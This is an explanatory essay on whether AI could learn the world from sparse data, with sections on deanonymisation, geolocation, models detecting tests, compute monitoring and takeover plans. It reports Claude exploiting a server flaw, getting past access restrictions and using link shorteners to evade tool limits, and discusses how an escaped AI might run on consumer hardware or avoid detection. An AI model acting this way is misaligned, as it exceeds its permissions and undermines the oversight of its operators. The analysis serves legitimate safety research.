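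Failure would be harder to interpret. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, so a model could fall short of Einstein and still be better than most experts at learning from sparse data. A graded test would be more useful. Researchers could start with no hints, then add them one at a time and record how many the model needed: first the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity, then the equivalence principle, and finally curved geometry. If a model that could do research-level mathematics still failed with all three, that would count heavily against the trained-mind reading and show that Zahavy had conceded too much about deduction. If it succeeded once it had the equivalence principle but never before, his argument about the leap would look much stronger.

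## Recognising authors, places and tests from small clues

Discovering general relativity requires a model to produce a theory it has never read. The takeover scenarios require a mind to work out who made it and where it is, which may be easier. Nobody has measured exactly that ability, but researchers have tested whether trained models can profile a stranger, name an author, locate a photograph and recognise a test.

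### What a few comments reveal

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 Reddit profiles with about 11 comments each and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes of the writers, including age, income and place of birth. In one illustrative example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

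GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label for 85.5% of 1,066 attributes, and one of its first three guesses matched for 95.2%. The study has no separate human score because the labels were the researchers' own judgements, which took them about 112 hours to make. They could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 had only the text. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with well-informed people, who may sometimes have been wrong.

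GPT-4 was 84% accurate on clues that the researchers had to look up, such as the name of a local drink, and 78% accurate on clues that took more reasoning but no searching. This suggests that it relied heavily on facts it already knew. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes place names and other personal details, accuracy on location fell only from 86% to about 55%.

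### Naming the author

SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished political column, even when she was logged out. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle got the same result from 124 to 1,441 words, depending on the piece. Both have published a great deal under their own names. But a commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* observed that half of readers had confirmed the ability and half had reported the opposite.

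A much larger test explains the disagreement. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. One collection contained 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 researchers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

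It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for those who had not posted there at all.

Models can recognise authors from the content of a text as well as its style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 new papers and asked which researchers worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked directly who wrote the paper. Self-citations can make an author much easier to identify. In published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of the others.

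The only human baseline is weak. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed twenty graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers each and asked them to choose each paper's author from five experts. The researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model released in 2024, was right 42% of the time. A close colleague of the candidates might do far better.

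### Why a paragraph can be enough

Picking one author from a million takes about 20 bits. Suppose a model knows how each of a million people writes and considers them equally likely. Suppose also that each word of a passage is, on average, b bits less surprising given the true author's habits than given anyone else's. After n words, the probability of the true author is about

1 / (1 + 1,000,000 × 2^(−nb)).

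If b is 0.2 bits per word, a 125-word passage supplies 25 bits and the probability is 97%. The probability falls to 51% if b is 0.16, which gives 20 bits, and to 0.6% if b is 0.1. These values of b are invented, but they are small compared with the information in a word. The language models that Kim and colleagues trained had losses of between four and six bits per token, so a few per cent of that could be enough.

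A rare detail can supply many bits at once. If one in 300 users of a forum lives in Melbourne, picking out that city takes about eight bits, and a mention of a "hook turn" might supply them all. Personal details also add up. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex single out 87% of Americans. Picking one person from 250 million takes 28 bits. Sex supplies one bit, a birth date within 80 years about 15, and one of roughly 30,000 postcodes about 15 more, so together they supply up to 31.

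Recognising an author is easier when there are fewer candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a public list of 3,672 conference reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Choosing one name from the list takes about 12 bits of information, so a review is more likely to contain enough to identify its author.

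Lermen and colleagues measured how adding candidates affects matching. Their system matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after they removed names and links from the accounts. With the system set so that 90% of its guesses were correct, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Singling out one account in the larger pool takes 6.5 more bits of information, but the success rate fell by only 13 percentage points. They project a success rate of about 45% for a million accounts. The system worked from summaries of whole accounts, which hold much more evidence than a paragraph.

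In these cases the model uses the clue to pick one possibility from many that it already knows or can look up, much as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. It could not learn who Piper is, what a columnist does or how English works from the 125 words of Piper's column alone.

### Locating a photograph

The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so placing a photograph in the right square kilometre takes about 27 bits of information. Placing it in the right country, out of 200, takes fewer than eight. Any photograph holds far more data than that, but only a viewer who knows how places differ can use that data to locate it.

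Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu located a picture of a road. Casapu is the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level photograph was taken. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal to him, and what looked like eucalyptus trees suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. The signposts gave him one bit of information by deciding between two options, and they were useful only because he knew what signposts look like in both countries.

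Models have been nearly as good as strong players for some time. The programmer Simon Willison reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a player just below the top division, over five rounds. Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won the other two by larger margins. *GeoRC* (2026), which compares models with Casapu and two other top players, finds it unclear whether experts or machines are more accurate. The players explained their answers better.

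Models are worse at working out where a picture was taken when it contains few clues or shows an unfamiliar region. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models that could search the web, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56%. Models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, and neither web search nor extra reasoning reliably helped when clues were scarce. Newer models may well do better.

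Wrong answers are often partly right. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a test in which the research group Bellingcat asked models where a photograph of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel was taken. The answer was Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Most of the older models named the right country, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel.

Photo tests can also measure the wrong thing. For example, if one photographer's pictures appear in both the training and test data, a system might recognise the photographer and infer the place from that. *Where or Who?* (2026) warns that such "photographer leakage" changes which systems rank highest.

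### Telling a test from real use

Distinguishing a test from real use is a binary choice, so it takes at most one bit of information. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, below a human baseline of 0.92. On transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, the best score was 0.95.

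*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. A model reads a whole transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether someone needs the output for a real task. Its score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked for one could fail with another. Twelve models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model beat the older ones. The researchers reported no human score.

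Part of this ability may come from artefacts in the collection. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats rather than agent sessions, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a rule that calls every chat a test would score about 0.60. In one experiment, differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. All six judging models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of their style.

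The answer also depends on how the question is worded. For two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind the interaction, but usually did when they asked where the interaction came from. Both answers are defensible, since a test can consist of a real task. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not show how often a model would notice a test unprompted.

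### When the right answer is unfamiliar

Desai and colleagues asked models to rate how well they knew each Reddit account from its username alone, then compared these ratings with the models' accuracy. They also varied how much reasoning each model did before answering. The table gives the results for Fable 5.2.

| Model's familiarity with the account | Accuracy, low effort | Accuracy, maximum effort |
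|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| A little | 8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 70% | 85% |
| High | 88% | 89% |

More reasoning helps most when the model has learned a little about the writer, presumably because it can recover weakly memorised details, and much less when it has learned nothing about them. The observers in Yudkowsky's parable think for years about each grid, but for this kind of task extra thought is a poor substitute for having read the person's work.

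The same study also tested whether Fable 5.2 could identify which model wrote a text and which company made that model, a task close to a machine working out who made it. It named the right company for 99.8% of texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. Out of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, it named the exact model once. It attributed at least 89% of the texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. Those models may have learned from Claude's output, so the resemblance could be real, but the attribution is still wrong. When Fable 5.2 lacks a good description of the true source, it names the most similar familiar one.

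Good models are often uncertain in such cases. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25%, it named the right author 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the least accurate model in the study.

Internet access can make up for some missing knowledge. Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents anonymised summaries of 338 Hacker News users and let them search the web. The agents correctly identified 226 users, named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to guess for the rest. The users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, and people who do this are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. A system without internet access would have to rely on its training and the input it was given.

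These results are the strongest evidence yet for the trained-mind reading. The models extracted facts that most readers would miss from a few hundred words, and the private reviews show that they had not memorised the answers. The results have almost no bearing on the blank-start reading, because a network with random parameters could receive the same 25 bits but would have no learned authors, cities or companies to choose between.

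A trained mind can identify its makers more easily if it has read about them. A language model's training text describes the companies that build language models, but Yudkowsky's observers had read nothing about their makers. They had to imagine what kinds of creature might be sending the grids before they could choose among the possibilities, and recognition tests do not measure that ability.

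## What the evidence implies for takeover scenarios

Recognising something from small clues depends on earlier learning, and some sceptics think a superintelligence with no earlier learning is impossible even in principle.

### Whether intelligence can start from nothing

A pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain made this case on LessWrong, in response to the dispute over the falling apple. The argument begins with the point that data contain limited information. For example, if someone with three siblings reveals only that the first is male and the second is female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third.

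Even when the data contain the answer, extracting it may take too much work. A map of 200 cities determines the shortest round trip through all of them, but there are about 2 × 10³⁷² possible trips to compare. People avoid such searches by reusing what they have already worked out. For example, a child who knows the times tables can multiply large numbers without repeated addition. On this view, intelligence is mostly stored knowledge, and each new piece depends on earlier ones.

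A designer could try to supply the missing knowledge through a well-chosen inductive bias. The computer scientist replies that the knowledge would still have to come from somewhere. A network that started, by extraordinary luck, with exactly the parameters of a fully trained one would already know everything the trained network knows. Someone has to provide the right assumptions, and human designers have a poor record at this. Computer vision researchers spent years writing rules by hand for detecting edges and shapes, until networks that learned their own rules outperformed the handwritten ones.

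The city example is weaker than it looks, because a problem that can't be solved by brute force can still be manageable with other methods. Commenters pointed out that programs can find routes through millions of cities that are probably within 2 or 3% of the shortest. Mathematicians have also found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places, using methods that rule out most routes without trying them.

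Another commenter cited AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and no human games, and rediscovered centuries of chess theory by playing against itself. Each step built on earlier knowledge, as the sceptics say it must, but none needed new observations. AlphaZero did have the exact rules, though. A machine that had seen three webcam frames would not know the rules of the world, so it could only practise in worlds it had made up.

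A superintelligence might not need to settle on one set of rules before acting. A third commenter suggested that it could keep millions of hypotheses in memory and act on whatever most of them agree about, such as that objects fall. This would help it catch an apple, but would help much less with a plan that depends on how one particular person will react, because the hypotheses that fit three frames would disagree about the person's reaction.

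### What slow learners can tell us about the limit

Defenders of the sparse-data premise answer that inefficient machines tell us nothing about what an ideal reasoner could infer. Bayes' rule gives a way to check this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Today's models need trillions of words, but this is weak evidence about whether an ideal reasoner could learn the world from a few frames of video. Text has been cheap and computation expensive, so we should expect developers to have built data-hungry models either way. There is better evidence against the claim that a system like today's could do so from a blank start, because somebody would probably have noticed by now if it were true.

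The table shows how the calculation works for someone who begins at 50% on each claim. The likelihoods are invented.

| Claim | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reading | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Blank-start reading, for some future kind of system | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Blank-start reading, for systems like today's | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The defenders are therefore right about the limit reading. But by the same calculation, the evidence could hardly have contradicted that reading, so they can't count its consistency with the evidence as a success.

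Deliberate attempts to save data are more informative than token counts. Kim and colleagues tried this and projected a fivefold saving at most, which is some further evidence against the idea that a system built along current lines could start with no knowledge and learn the world from very little data. Children are evidence that future systems could need less data than current ones, though even a child needs far more than three frames of film.

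A takeover scenario requires a machine that someone could build. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner needs unlimited computation, so the claim that it can learn the world from very little data could be true without making any takeover scenario more likely.

### One missing discovery or six

Byrnes thinks that the brain learns from far less data than today's neural networks, and that researchers don't yet know how. He expects the answer to be fairly simple. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it must fit in a small genome. People later invented farming and rockets with the same brain design they had on the savannah.

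His forecast resembles the older takeover stories. Once the new kind of AI starts to do anything impressive, he expects turning it into a superintelligence to take zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most about two years. He thinks one gaming graphics card will be roughly enough to train a system that matches a person's ability and speed. Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system, and governments that monitored only large data centres would miss most of those groups.

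His case for such cheap training rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and sample efficiency is only a small part of it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. A commenter who allowed one byte per synapse got 100 terabytes, 8,000 times as much.

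Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, starts from the same gap and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far away. Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats fast learning from little new data as part of what general intelligence means. The main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games, then played against itself for what Bouchard gives as 60,000 years. A person who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. (Another estimate, from the published details of the training, puts the self-play at about 13,300 years, which would make the ratio nearly 600.)

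Bouchard adds that many skills leave few records to learn from. For example, psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, and a later note puts the chance by the end of 2034 at well under one in 5,000.

Some of the supporting claims no longer hold. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. Six months later AI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Bouchard also expected AI systems to fail whenever a situation didn't match their training data, but by late 2026 models were solving the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people. The point about lasting skills has held up better. In Epoch AI's card-game test, even models that took notes barely improved over 30 games.

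Bouchard's confidence depends heavily on how many discoveries are missing. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: data efficiency, planning at several levels of detail, learning continuously, learning from video, generalising to new situations, and reliability. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being solved by 2032. If the six are independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, which is close to Bouchard's forecast. If one good algorithm would solve all six, as Byrnes's view suggests, the chance is 30%.

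The 30% is made up, but the calculation shows why two people can agree about the gap and disagree so much about the danger. Human efficiency is good evidence that a better way of learning exists, but poor evidence about how soon anyone will find it or how suddenly AI will improve afterwards. Byrnes has said that his view and Bouchard's sound compatible to him, and they are mostly compatible on the facts about learning.

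### Paying for efficiency with computation

In a 2026 essay, the LessWrong author who debated driving with Byrnes rejects both conclusions, arguing that most of the gap disappears once comparisons allow for what people know in advance, the senses they learn through, and the size of their brains. Known methods, such as practising inside a learned model of the world, should close the rest of the gap, but most of them use more computation for each observation. A system that learned the world from little data would then need a lot of hardware, so controls on computing power would still be useful.

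Experiments with today's methods mostly support this. EfficientZero V2 and the ensembles of Kim and colleagues both saved data by doing far more computation. Training on cellular automata before text is an exception because it also made the later training faster, but the essay's author expects such easy gains to run out.

Known methods can't show what resources an undiscovered one would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an efficient learner doesn't have to use as much power as a data centre, though it's unclear whether silicon chips could match that. By the essay's estimate, training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the computation available from the best consumer card. If a thousand cards were enough, many companies and universities could afford them.

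Cost is another reason to doubt that monitoring would catch everyone. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated, very roughly, that a human lifetime involves 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025. If a better algorithm could learn as a person does with the same amount, many people and organizations could afford to run it.

The essay's author is less confident about hardware after training, because a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it. A finished AGI might run on one consumer card, although it would have trouble learning much more there. This matters more for a takeover scenario than the cost of training, because an AI that escaped from a data centre could perhaps survive on ordinary computers with the knowledge it already had. It would need more computing power to improve much.

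### Knowledge acquired before the first conversation

An AI that learns slowly can still become dangerous if its owners let it finish learning. The observers in Yudkowsky's parable needed internet access before they could read their makers' physics papers. A current language model is trained on many physics papers before anyone uses it, along with software manuals, novels and arguments about how to contain AI.

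Dwarkesh Patel stresses how inefficient this training is, but he also explains why companies pay for it. Nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because a person has one lifetime and works on one project at a time. But a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. A billion-dollar training run spread over ten billion sessions would cost ten cents a session.

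AI agents already use broad knowledge in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. The real-world impact was minimal, and none of this resembles a takeover. But Claude already knew what servers and shortened links are, so it didn't have to infer this from a few observations.

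The sparse-data premise mattered most to the argument about confinement, and broad training changes that argument. A model disconnected from the internet after training loses access to recent news and private details, but it keeps most of what it learned. The people who talk to it give it more information, often without meaning to.

Developers could instead leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. This would make the premise relevant again, because the model would have to work out the missing parts from whatever remained. But the leaks into talkie's training data showed that it is hard to exclude a subject completely.

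Recent arguments for the danger do not need the premise either. According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares controlling a superintelligence to flying a very difficult space mission. One wrong expectation about the destination can wreck a spacecraft, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers can build another lander, but people who lose control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt. AI companies also lack the engineers' precision when they try to give a system particular goals.

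That argument applies equally to a superintelligence that needed trillions of words to learn what it knows. In the comparison, people are the ones with little data, because they can't study a superintelligence before one exists.

### What still takes experiments

Broad knowledge doesn't remove the need to try things out. titotal accepts that a real AGI would face far fewer constraints than a machine with two or three frames, but argues that some deductions will always need the right observations and equipment. *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, which summarises several of titotal's essays, makes a wider version of this case. One of its examples is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that a material can conduct electricity. Physicists know the underlying equations, but no existing method can guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material. Such calculations vary enormously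 in difficulty, so an AI that mastered band gaps might still fail at the next problem in materials science.

Missing facts can be a bigger obstacle than hard calculations. A random 12-character password, drawn from the 94 characters on an ordinary keyboard, is one of about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, so a single guess has almost no chance, even if the guesser knows everything about the password's owner. But an intruder may not need the password. In one of Anthropic's cases, a software flaw was enough to run commands on the server. Proof that one route is closed is therefore weak evidence that a plan with other routes would fail.

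Takeover plans that depend on new technology are harder to complete by thought alone. A critical comment in *That Alien Message the Animation*, a discussion of a film version of the parable, notes that the observers have a whole universe to compute and run physical experiments in. An AI in a data centre has only the equipment that people give it. Even if it thinks fast, an experiment that depends on bacterial growth has to wait for the bacteria to divide at their usual rate.

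Protein folding, the first step in Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, offers some support to both sides. Finding the shape of a single protein once took years of laboratory work, and programs now predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. But those programs learned from a large collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Predicting what a new protein will do inside a cell is still much harder than predicting its shape.

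In a LessWrong debate with a sceptic, a defender compared such doubts to a hypothetical claim from the 1500s that people could never learn what the Sun is made of because they couldn't collect a sample. Astronomers later found out from its light. The defender added that an AI could choose molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, could build experiments into its plan instead of doing them beforehand, and would need only one of its plans to work. Even so, the defender would not bet either way, at even odds, on whether a superintelligence could design working nanobots without any earlier experiments.

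Having many plans helps an AI less if failures attract attention. Twenty independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, would give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that the AI tries them one after another, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 10% chance of exposing the AI and ending the effort, and an 80% chance of neither. The chance of eventual success falls to 49%. Launching all the plans at once would avoid some of this risk, but the AI couldn't then learn from its early mistakes. A shared mistake about chemistry could also ruin all twenty. According to titotal, experiments improve people's chances mainly because they take time, go wrong, and may be noticed.

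People also change their behaviour once they know their opponent. Some leading StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing because the top league has only about 200 players in each region, so they met it repeatedly and learned its habits. AlphaStar could not adapt in return because its training had ended. An AI attempting a takeover would face opponents who adapt in the same way. Unless it could learn from a few encounters, it might not keep an early advantage.

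Patel expects companies to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a need for data would slow such a process but not stop it. For example, if the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 24 months. If poor sample efficiency makes every round 50% longer, the series takes 36 months, but progress still accelerates.

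The constant 50% may be optimistic. Forethought also points out that automated AI researchers will at first rely on a large body of human writing about the transformer, and no such writing will exist for the new techniques they discover. They would then have to understand those techniques from their own limited results, as Einstein did with general relativity in 1917, when he understood it less well than physicists do today. If the delay grew with each round, the acceleration could weaken or stop.
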